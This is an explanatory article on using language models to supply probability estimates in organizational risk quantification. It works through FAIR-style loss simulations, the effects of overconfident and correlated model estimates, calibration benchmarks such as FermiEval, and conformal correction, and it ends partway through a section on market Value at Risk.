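# Language Models as Estimators in Organizational Risk Quantification

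## How organizations estimate losses and where a language model comes in

Risk quantification means expressing a risk as a probability distribution of money lost over a period, usually a year. For example, a firm might calculate that it has a one in ten chance of losing more than $1 million to a danger next year, rather than rating that danger "high" or "medium". It can then compare that figure with the price of insurance or better defences. The calculation needs both the loss event frequency, which is how many times a year the firm expects a given kind of loss to happen, and the loss magnitude, which is the money it loses each time.

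Firms used to estimate both numbers from loss records and the judgment of people who knew the business. Analysts can now also ask a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of text and generates text in response to requests. The problems this can cause depend on how the numbers are used and on the difficulties people have long had in estimating them.

### Factor Analysis of Information Risk

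Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is an information security method that spells out the whole calculation. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from before May 2018, described it as the approach banks used most often for cyber threats. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes FAIR as an open standard, along with a companion glossary, *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, which defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss".

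An analysis starts from a scenario narrow enough that someone could count its occurrences. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer worries about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a company's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In its scenario, a criminal group encrypts the systems that run the factories, production stops, and the manufacturer bears the cost. The firm's analyst estimates a loss event frequency of 0.05 to 0.5 events a year, or between one event every twenty years and one every two years, and a loss magnitude of $0.5 million to $8 million per event.

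Each of those pairs is a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should fall between the low and high figures nine times in ten. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, the part of the standard that covers method, splits the remaining tenth evenly, so the true value should fall below the low figure one time in twenty and above the high figure equally often. The 90% level is a compromise between certainty and precision. A range of 1 foot to 1,000 feet certainly contains the wingspan of a Boeing 787 but is too wide to help anyone build a hangar, while "exactly 107 feet" is precise but wrong.

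When an analyst cannot put a defensible range on loss frequency directly, FAIR breaks it into how often attackers try and the probability that an attempt succeeds. FAIR calls this probability vulnerability and defines it as the chance that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the firm's defences. It also divides loss magnitude into six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. Each can arise directly or through the reactions of customers, courts and regulators. Breaking a question up can make it possible to estimate an answer. Someone who doesn't know how many plays Shakespeare wrote can still guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. But it also increases the number of quantities to estimate, and The Open Group advises analysts to break them down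 no further than their data require.

The standard way to turn the two ranges into a distribution of annual loss is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst first chooses a probability curve to fit each range. For loss magnitude this is often a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of rare, very large values. To simulate one year, the computer draws a value from the frequency curve, say 0.2 events per year, and then a number of events consistent with that frequency, which is zero in most simulated years. It draws a loss from the loss curve for each event and adds the losses up. The computer repeats this process many thousands of times. Together, the simulated years give the average annual loss, the chance of exceeding any threshold, and the loss that nine years in ten stay below.

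The simulation's estimate of annual ransomware loss is based entirely on the four numbers the analyst entered and the curves fitted to them, so an error in any of these affects the estimate.

### The bank workshop

Banks use scenario analysis to estimate the same two numbers for rare and severe cases of operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. According to *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, scenario analysis typically means a workshop. Senior managers, business managers and risk staff meet with colleagues from functions such as compliance, human resources and IT to discuss what could happen and what it would cost.

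*Structured Scenarios* (Yao, Condamin and Naim, 2018) describes a typical scenario meeting. Participants receive a storyline, examples of losses at other firms and a few business figures. They then estimate a frequency and a severity, or several severities at fixed frequencies, such as once in ten years and once in a hundred. *Scenario quantification for operational risk modeling*, a problem statement from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, gives the example of a one-in-five-year event costing $100,000 to $500,000.

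Yao and colleagues tried a more structured method with a group of American banks. It splits each scenario into the resources exposed, the chance of an event striking each one, and the impact. In their worked example, a cyber attack on a bank's critical applications, they simulated a million years with five applications, a 5% to 20% chance of an attack on each, and a recovery time of 2 to 12 days for attacks meant to last. The method is close to FAIR apart from its vocabulary. Even with a shared structure, the banks' answers differed widely. For some scenarios, the one-in-a-thousand loss ranged from one to ten days of revenue. The presenters attributed this partly to real differences between the businesses and partly to how the experts perceived their own controls.

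### Why firms ask people at all

Large losses are rare but make up most of the total. Yao and colleagues cite figures from ORX, an association through which banks pool loss data, showing that fewer than 0.5% of events accounted for more than 75% of total losses over six years. Most banks have therefore never experienced most of the events that matter to them. The manufacturer is even worse off. If its true frequency is 0.05 events a year, it has about a 78% chance of recording no events in five years, and it could not tell from that record whether it is safe or has been lucky.

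Other firms' records are of limited use for estimating losses. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) reviewed research on the cost and frequency of cyber incidents. Public breach reports list the victims but not how many firms were at risk, so analysts cannot use them to calculate a frequency for any one firm. Three studies of operational-loss databases found mean losses of $41 million, $66 million and about $43 million, with medians between $1.5 million and $4.7 million. A comparable mean from another dataset was less than a tenth as large. None of the reviewed studies separated out the cost of ransomware, so an analyst in 2021 would have found no published loss figure in that literature for the manufacturer's exact scenario.

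So firms ask experts, but some practitioners doubt the resulting estimates. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, called the modelled loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

### Keeping the experts accurate

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probability estimates from people who know a subject. The structure is meant to counter known errors in unaided judgment. The *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), issued by four US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS), lists overconfidence and anchoring among the biases of scenario workshops. Overconfident experts state intervals that are too narrow, and anchored experts give estimates too close to a number they were shown beforehand. Remedies for these biases can conflict. The regulators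 wanted participants to receive detailed background, including internal and external loss data, but OSFI observed that people who consult past losses tend to base their answers on past experience.

Calibration training tries to reduce overconfidence, so that an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. In the Open Group's method, the expert starts with an absurdly wide range, narrows it, and then takes a test that the Open Group credits to the author Douglas Hubbard. The expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. This matches the range to the expert's confidence but doesn't show whether that confidence is justified.

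The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, structures how a group of experts makes estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which experts read the same briefing and each gives an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they differ and what the outliers argued. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from deciding the outcome by speaking first. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

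Roger Cooke's "classical model", published in 1991, tests experts and weights their estimates by the results. Besides the real questions, each expert answers seed questions whose true answers the organizers know or will soon learn, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which over many questions should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from those proportions by chance at least as much as the tested expert did. With N seed questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, it is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p).

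Suppose experts answer ten seed questions. An expert scores about 0.68 if the true answers fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 across the bins. Another expert scores about 0.014 if they fall 2, 3, 2 and 3, so that half lie outside that expert's 90% intervals. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone below a cutoff. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the overconfident one gets about a fiftieth of the other's weight, or none. The method's weak point is the supply of seed questions, which have to resemble the real ones. For rare losses at a single firm, there may be few with known answers.

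*Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them*, another Risk.net article, estimates the opportunity cost of one workshop hour with ten senior managers at €30,000 to €50,000.

### Three ways a model can supply the numbers

In the simplest case, an analyst describes the manufacturer to a chatbot, asks for a low and a high figure for frequency and magnitude, and copies the reply into the simulation. Tony Martin-Vegue, a FAIR practitioner, advises analysts to ask human experts for a low, a typical and a high number, never a single one, and the same request works on a model. In *Book Preview* he recommends using language models to find data, frame scenarios and draft early analyses, and leaving the judgment to the analyst. The analyst at least writes the question and sees everything in it, including any earlier estimate pasted in for context.

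Risk software typically shows a form with a field for each factor. A vendor can connect a language model that fills in the fields from a short description of the firm, so the user sees the completed form but not the request sent to the model. Patrick Naim, one of the presenters of *Structured Scenarios* and chief executive of the consultancy Elseware, argues against this use in *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview. He thinks figures that a model generates directly would be unstable, because the same question can get different answers, and he lists the "illusion of objectivity" created by structured output as one of the risks. Elseware's research tool, TrustAgent, starts from a person's estimate, such as a 5% chance of an attack that disrupts services for more than four hours, and has the model look for evidence against it.

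The most ambitious arrangement replaces the workshop with a simulated expert panel, in which several instances of a language model each play a different expert and software combines their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz run the Delphi method this way, typically with five personas. Another instance acts as facilitator and summarizes the arguments for higher and lower values between rounds. The final figure is the panel's mean or median. Where the simulated experts gave full percentile ranges, Lorenz and Fritz pooled them with the equal-weight version of Cooke's model, which weights all experts equally instead of testing them. They argue that an organization can afford this approach, inspect the written reasons, and rerun the whole panel when the evidence changes. A human workshop cannot be rerun cheaply. However, the simulated experts all run on the same underlying language model and differ mainly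 in the personas they are given.

In any of these arrangements, a model may be extracting a figure from records or estimating one. In the Open Group's example, a random employee asked how many laptops the company loses in a year gives an opinion, while the IT department can give a count from its records. A language model that reads three years of incident tickets and reports eleven lost laptops is extracting, and anyone can check the count against the tickets. A model that supplies 0.05 to 0.5 ransomware events a year for a firm that has never had one is estimating, and the firm has no past events to check the figure against. Many inputs mix the two. In the critical-applications scenario, the revenue that depends on internet banking came from business data, but the probability of an attack came from experts, and even the revenue figure needs a judgment about next year.

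Estimation is the focus here because a wrong estimate can enter the simulation looking exactly like a right one. Four failures matter most, and each does more damage under over-reliance, when people accept a model's output although their own judgment or a check would have done better. Anchoring occurs when a number in the request, such as last year's loss figure, pulls the model's estimate toward it. Training-data contamination occurs when text the model learned from shapes its estimate or its test score. That text might be an unreliable published average or the answer to the test question. Error correlation is the degree to which two estimators are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If it is high, firms consulting similar models could all understate the same loss. A model, like a person, is overconfident if its 90% intervals contain the true value less than 90% of the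 time. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called coverage.

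## How input errors change a loss estimate

The lognormal curve that analysts often fit to a 90% interval describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre and another 5% lie equally far above it, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The analyst takes the natural logarithms of the low and high figures, uses their midpoint as the centre, μ, and divides their difference by 3.29 to get the standard deviation, σ:

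μ = (ln low + ln high) / 2

σ = (ln high − ln low) / 3.29

Varonis' *Practical Cyber Threat Cost Analysis*, a guide from a data security company, teaches this conversion as part of Douglas Hubbard's method, and Security Boulevard (2019) published the same two formulas as Python code. The resulting curve has a median of e^μ, a mean of e^(μ + σ²/2), and a 99th percentile, which one loss in a hundred exceeds, of e^(μ + 2.326σ). The mean is higher than the median because a few very large losses pull it up. The ratio of the mean to the median depends only on σ, and because the formula for the mean squares σ, a moderate error in the width of an interval can cause a large error in the mean.

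The manufacturer's loss magnitude range of $0.5 million to $8 million gives a median of $2 million and a σ of 0.843. The mean loss per event is about $2.9 million and the 99th percentile is about $14 million. The manufacturer's loss event frequency range of 0.05 to 0.5 a year gives a median of 0.158, a σ of 0.700 and a mean of 0.202. Multiplying the two means gives an expected annual loss of about $0.58 million.

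Few years would have losses close to that. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, a worked example published online, draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. With this method, the manufacturer has no ransomware loss in about 83% of simulated years. Netflix's open-source library *riskquant* takes a range for magnitude but a single figure for frequency. An analyst who entered the median frequency of 0.158 would get an expected annual loss of only $0.45 million, because a single figure leaves out the possibility that attacks are much more common.

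### Intervals that are too narrow

Suppose the manufacturer's intervals came from a language model and contain the true value only 63% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports this coverage for the 90% intervals of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. On a normal curve, 63% of values lie within 0.896 standard deviations of the centre. The analyst assumed that each end of the interval was 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, so the correct σ is 1.645 / 0.896, or 1.83, times the one the analyst calculated.

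Both medians stay where they were, but σ rises to 1.55 for magnitude and 1.28 for frequency. The mean loss per event becomes $6.6 million, the 99th percentile $73 million, and the mean frequency 0.36 events a year. The expected annual loss is now $2.4 million, about four times the original figure. The same calculation for other levels of coverage gives:

| Actual coverage of the "90%" intervals | σ multiplied by | Mean loss per event | 99th percentile per event | Expected annual loss |
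|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | $2.9 million | $14 million | $0.58 million |
| 80% | 1.28 | $3.6 million | $25 million | $0.85 million |
| 63% | 1.83 | $6.6 million | $73 million | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 2.44 | $17 million | $240 million | $11 million |

Intervals that are too wide distort the loss estimate less than intervals that are too narrow. If the manufacturer's intervals actually had 97% coverage, the correct expected loss would be $0.45 million, about a fifth below the calculated loss.

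Overconfidence distorts estimates of large losses most. Suppose the manufacturer is deciding whether to buy insurance for losses above $10 million. Taken at face value, its intervals imply that such a loss will happen about once in 176 years. If the intervals contain the true value 63% of the time, it would happen about once in 19 years. A firm could reasonably go without insurance at the first rate and buy it at the second.

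### What the calculation assumes

These figures assume that the medians are right, or at least too high as often as they are too low. The wider curve includes the uncertainty from such random errors. A consistent bias in one direction has different effects.

They also assume a lognormal shape. Coverage measures how often the true value falls outside an interval but not how far outside, so that distance comes from the assumed lognormal curve. Woods and colleagues fitted six kinds of curve to the cyber liability prices of 26 insurers and found that none consistently fit best. For the insurer with the most prices, the lognormal curve's predictions were off by 39% on average and mostly too low, which tends to happen when a curve has too little weight in its tail. The best-fitting curve for that insurer, the gamma, was off by about 19%.

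The manufacturer's σ is also small compared with those in published loss data. In the operational-loss databases that Woods and colleagues reviewed, the mean loss was 14 to 28 times the median. A lognormal curve with that ratio has a σ of 2.3 to 2.6, though part of the spread comes from mixing firms of very different sizes. *rq prototype*, a worked example in the programming language R, uses a σ of 3.07 for breach losses, taken from a 2022 industry report. The 90% interval then runs from about $1,800 to $44 million, and the mean is about 111 times the median of $285,000. If that interval were as overconfident as in the 63% case, the corrected mean would be an implausible $2.2 trillion per breach. An analyst using curves this wide has to cap the loss at what the firm could lose, and the choice of cap has a large effect on the result.

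Finally, the calculation treats errors in frequency and magnitude as independent, but weak defences could make attacks both more frequent and more costly. If the logarithms of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.5, the expected annual loss would rise from $0.58 million to $0.77 million at face value, and from $2.4 million to $6.4 million with 63% coverage.

### Medians in the wrong place

Anchoring mainly moves the centre of an estimate. Suppose a low figure in the request leads a model to halve both of the manufacturer's medians but keep the ratio between the ends of each interval the same, which leaves each σ unchanged. Frequency becomes 0.025 to 0.25 and magnitude $0.25 million to $4 million. The mean frequency and the mean loss per event both halve, so the expected annual loss falls to a quarter, or $0.14 million. The 99th percentile of a single loss also halves, to $7 million.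 Overconfidence distorts the 99th percentile more than the mean, with a fivefold error in the 99th percentile and a 2.3-fold error in the mean loss per event in the 63% case.

Errors in the medians and in the interval widths can add to each other or cancel out. If the manufacturer's original medians were half the true values and its intervals had 63% coverage, the correct expected loss would be about 17 times the calculated one. If the medians were instead twice the true values, the correct expected loss would be $0.60 million, close to the $0.58 million the analyst calculated. The calculated 99th percentile would still be too low, at $14 million instead of $36 million, and a firm that compared only its average losses with the forecast would not notice this error.

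### Many firms, few independent estimates

Suppose 50 manufacturers each estimate how often ransomware hits firms in their industry. If their errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the average is much more accurate than a typical one. Averaging does not remove errors that the firms share.

Let each firm's error have variance s², and let the errors of any two firms have correlation ρ. The average of N estimates then has an error variance of

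s² × (N + N(N − 1)ρ) / N² = s² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The N inside the bracket comes from each firm's own error, and N(N − 1)ρ comes from pairs of firms erring together. The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of estimators:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, 50 firms are equivalent to 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6, independent estimators. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one model. At that correlation, 50 firms are equivalent to 50 / 35.3, or about 1.4, independent estimators.

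Adding firms barely helps, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Even 1,000 firms with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than five independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who state probabilities. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains it by splitting a group's error into a part due to individual mistakes, which shrinks as experts join, and a part due to correlation, which stays constant. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

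Suppose each firm's frequency estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two. The average of 50 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 10%. If the firms' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be wrong by about 38%, and with a correlation of 0.7, by about 80%. The formula leaves out any bias that all the firms share on every question, such as a habit of understating frequency, and averaging does not reduce that bias.

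### Who bears the cost

Sharing a model with its competitors does not make the manufacturer's own estimate less accurate, but it harms anyone who combines many firms' estimates and treats agreement among them as confirmation.

Correlated errors make this mistake easy because they also make the estimates more alike. The expected variance between firms is s²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as the correlation rises. Suppose an insurer collects the 50 frequency estimates and calculates the average's margin of error in the usual way, from the spread between firms. At a correlation of 0.7, it would conclude that the average is typically within about 6% of the truth, when the typical error is 80%. If the average were too low, the insurer would undercharge all 50 policyholders, with no overcharged ones to make up the shortfall.

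Reinsurers, which insure insurers, are exposed to the same problem. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, simulated insurers and reinsurers that collectively used one to four models of catastrophe risk. The models were equally accurate overall, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. The simulation ran 400 times for each number of models, with the same catastrophes at the same times. Events in which more than 10% of firms failed occurred 4,212 times when all firms used the same model and 1,561 times when firms were divided among four. With one model, about 50% more risks went uninsured on average.

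In Heinrich and colleagues' simulation, using several models instead of one reduced mass failures, but by less when reinsurers were present. Without reinsurers, the count of mass failures fell from 4,385 with one model to 1,229 with four, or about 72%, compared with 63% with reinsurers. Reinsurance also let one firm's failure spread to others, and when two or more models were in use, mass failures were more common with reinsurers than without them. The benefit of variety partly reflects the simulation's design, which put each model's blind spot in a different place. Real models could share blind spots, in which case using four would help less.

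Insurers already rely on few model suppliers. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda in which the share using only one vendor's catastrophe model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by a working party of insurers, model vendors and academics, gives the 2011 floods in Thailand as an example of how expensive an omission in such models can be. Catastrophe models did not include the losses that firms suffer when a flood stops their suppliers. The floods hit many industrial estates at once and disrupted the global supply of hard drives. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated its liability at £1.4 billion, which also includes direct damage.

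A supervisor that compares banks' or insurers' estimates can mistake similarity for accuracy in the same way, and its own rules can make the estimates more similar. The working party warned that when a regulator has to approve a firm's model, it may mainly scrutinize models that do not fit its expectations. Firms then have a reason to submit models like those the regulator has already approved.

### When a better shared model leaves everyone worse off

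*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms can be worse off using a shared model, which correlates their errors, even when it is more accurate than their own experts. In the paper's example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and each candidate would be worth the same to either firm. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

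The algorithm helps whichever firm chooses first. If both firms use it, the other firm gets the algorithm's runner-up instead of a fresh judgment from its own evaluator. Suppose the algorithm is only slightly better than the evaluators, so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm expects to do equally well with either method. Its evaluator would give it a better expected result if the rival also used one, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

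The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm choosing second must do better on average when its rival is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. They also hold when there are three candidates and the errors follow either of two common bell-like curves, but they can fail in other cases. With 15 candidates and one of those curves, sharing a ranking can be better than using an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference.

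The losses in the worked examples are small. In a case with three candidates, the two firms' combined result was about 4% lower with the algorithm than with human evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result was about 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms together get at least half of the best achievable total when no firm can gain by changing its source alone. This limit requires that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows hires who cost more than they produce, and in that case a shared algorithm can turn a collective gain into a loss.

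The hiring result does not apply directly to loss estimates, because a firm that hires a candidate removes that person from the pool available to other firms, while one manufacturer's ransomware estimate does not affect another's. The closest equivalent in insurance is two insurers competing for the same low-risk customers.

A similar conflict does arise between firms and whoever pools their estimates, such as an insurer. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of 50 firms' human experts have a correlation of 0.2, while a shared language model's errors have a correlation of 0.7 between firms. Human experts who read the same industry reports might have a correlation higher than 0.2. If all 50 firms switch to the model, the insurer's average of their estimates improves only if the model's typical error is less than about 55% of the experts'. Between 55% and 100%, switching improves each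 firm's own estimate but makes the insurer's average worse.

Combining different models could reduce this conflict. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject most objections to shared algorithms, but they accept that replacing varied algorithms with a single one wastes information when the single one is only about as good as each of the others. An algorithm that combines all the varied ones can do at least as well as they did separately, and often better, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building it is always practical. For loss estimates, it would require models that come from several sources and make different errors.

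## Testing models' ranges against known answers

Measuring coverage requires questions whose answers are known or soon will be. The 63% coverage figure used to correct the manufacturer's loss estimate came from FermiEval, a test that Epstein and colleagues built from estimation questions unrelated to business losses.

### FermiEval

Fermi questions ask for a rough figure that a person has to reason out. One question in the test asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13), and another asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (about 10^11). Epstein and colleagues took 1,000 such questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and used 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Every answer is a whole power of ten. The model had to reply with two whole numbers, L and U, meaning that the answer lay between 10^L and 10^U with the requested confidence, which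 was 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%.

Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time. A miss meant that the correct answer was at least one whole power of ten outside the range. Three open-source models were also overconfident.

Coverage hardly changed as the requested confidence level rose. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. On a normal curve, a 99% interval is about 57% wider than a 90% interval, so a calibrated model would have widened its ranges considerably. Asking these models for a 99% range and treating it as a 90% one would have done almost nothing to correct their overconfidence. The answer format may be part of the reason, because a model could only widen its range by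 a factor of ten or leave it unchanged.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a hypothesis, the "perception tunnel", to explain the flat coverage. They suppose that a model has an implicit probability distribution for each answer, but that each reply treats one randomly positioned slice of it as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability and the requested level is 1 − α, the stated interval holds only β × (1 − α) of the full distribution. Under this hypothesis, coverage cannot exceed β, however high the requested level.

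The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with the coverage expected from a 65% slice if the full distribution were accurate. The last column shows another way of getting an interval from the same model.

| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage predicted by a 65% slice | Coverage of intervals built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
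| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The measured figures fit the tunnel, but they fit a flat line equally well, because each is based on 500 questions and has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The hypothesis suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times, then take the 5th percentile of all the low ends and the 95th percentile of all the high ends. Epstein and colleagues proved that, if the hypothesis is true, these two figures approach the correct percentiles of the model's full distribution, whatever the size of the slice. They did not test this on a model. Even if the remedy works, it recovers only the model's own distribution, which could be centred on the wrong value.

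Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token. For the last column, Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini gave to different powers of ten. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%, so the model's internal probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges did. But at the 90% level these intervals did worse on a score that penalizes both misses and width, because the loss of precision outweighed the extra coverage. The method also requires detailed token probabilities, which the suppliers of the other two models did not provide.

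### Learning a correction from past misses

The most effective remedy in FermiEval was conformal prediction, which widens every interval by an amount learned from earlier misses. It has four steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, along with the model's interval for each, running from L to U.
2. For each question, calculate a score s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true value. If y is outside the interval, the score is the distance by which the interval missed. If y is inside, the score is negative.
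3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 90% intervals and 500 questions, this is the 451st score. Call it q.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outward by q.

In FermiEval, L and U are exponents of ten, so a q of 1 divides the low end by ten and multiplies the high end by ten. The same method works on the logarithms of dollar amounts. If the correction calculated from past misses were a factor of three, the manufacturer's loss magnitude range of $0.5 million to $8 million would become about $0.17 million to $24 million.

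With this correction, the coverage of all three models came close to the requested level. The score that combines misses and width improved by 25% on average at the 90% level and by 59% at 99%. The correction also mathematically guarantees that a new interval contains the true value with at least the requested probability, however bad the original intervals were. This guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It applies to the average over all questions, so corrected intervals can still miss too often on the hardest ones.

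A firm would struggle to collect enough known cases for the calibration set. For a 90% interval, step 3 needs at least nine, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list. A 99% interval needs at least 99. With exactly nine cases, the correction for a 90% interval equals the worst miss, so one unusual event would widen every future range. The manufacturer expects about 0.2 ransomware events a year, so it would need about 45 years to collect nine losses of its own.

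Other firms' losses would fill the set sooner, but they may not be exchangeable with the manufacturer's next loss, because large losses are more likely to become public, firms differ in size, and criminals change their methods. Ranges for loss event frequency are even harder to test. At the end of a year the manufacturer knows how many attacks it suffered, usually none, but it never learns the underlying frequency, so it has no true value y to use in step 2.

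### Larger and newer models

The FermiEval models were small, cheap ones from 2024 and 2025. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger and mostly newer models on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the 2025 silver supply deficit. About a quarter of the questions were about business, finance and technology. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval.

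None of the models reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company. At Gemini's level of coverage, the manufacturer's expected annual loss would be about one and a half times the figure it calculated, compared with four times at 63% coverage.

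Unlike the FermiEval models, the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not by enough, and the shortfall was larger at 95% than at 80%. The models also tended to give wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the question was.

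Two of the findings are relevant to how an analyst words a request. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the request asked for a range without naming a confidence level, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 67%. Most models also exceeded 80% coverage when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% when it was above 100,000, and several fell below 50%. Loss magnitudes in dollars are usually in that upper range. The questions with larger answers may have been harder, though, and the study does not show whether asking for an answer in millions of dollars would improve coverage.

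Tests of some later models have measured a related skill, stating how likely a single answer is to be right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the easier version of the test, where it reported about 95% confidence and was right about 95% of the time. When the evidence was buried, its accuracy fell to 89% on answers where it reported about 94% confidence.

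*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A human tester had the smallest gap. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to well calibrated, with gaps of about 7 percentage points, while the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a gap of 34 points.

Good calibration on such tests may not carry over to difficult problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident about how many it would settle, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did settle. Its probabilities were therefore more useful for ranking the problems than for predicting how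 many it would settle.

None of these three tests required a numerical range. A model could judge well whether an answer is right and still give ranges that are too narrow.

### Tail losses from market prices

Financial markets offer a closer parallel to risk quantification, because they produce a new gain or loss every day. Banks use two measures of large market losses. Value at Risk at the 1% level is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Expected Shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed such a threshold. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of both measures by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for nine assets, including stock indices, a bond fund, commodities and cryptocurrencies, between October 2021 and March 2024.

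Pele and colleagues wrote out the previous 30 to 150 daily returns as a string of digits and had each language model continue the string 1,024 times. The continuations formed a distribution for the next day's return, so the models were not asked to state a range. The cutoff for the lowest 1% of that distribution was the Value at Risk. The researchers then counted how often actual losses exceeded it and compared the results with those of GARCH and EWMA models, two standard families of econometric model that estimate tomorrow's volatility mainly from recent price swings.

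GPT-3.5 did well when given only the last 30 days of prices. Losses passed its threshold on 0.5% to 1.5% of days, depending on the asset. For the cryptocurrency index, they passed it on 0.94% of days, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the basic GARCH and EWMA models. With longer price histories, GPT-3.5's thresholds became far too cautious. At 90 days, losses never passed them for seven of the nine assets. The econometric models were steadier on long histories.

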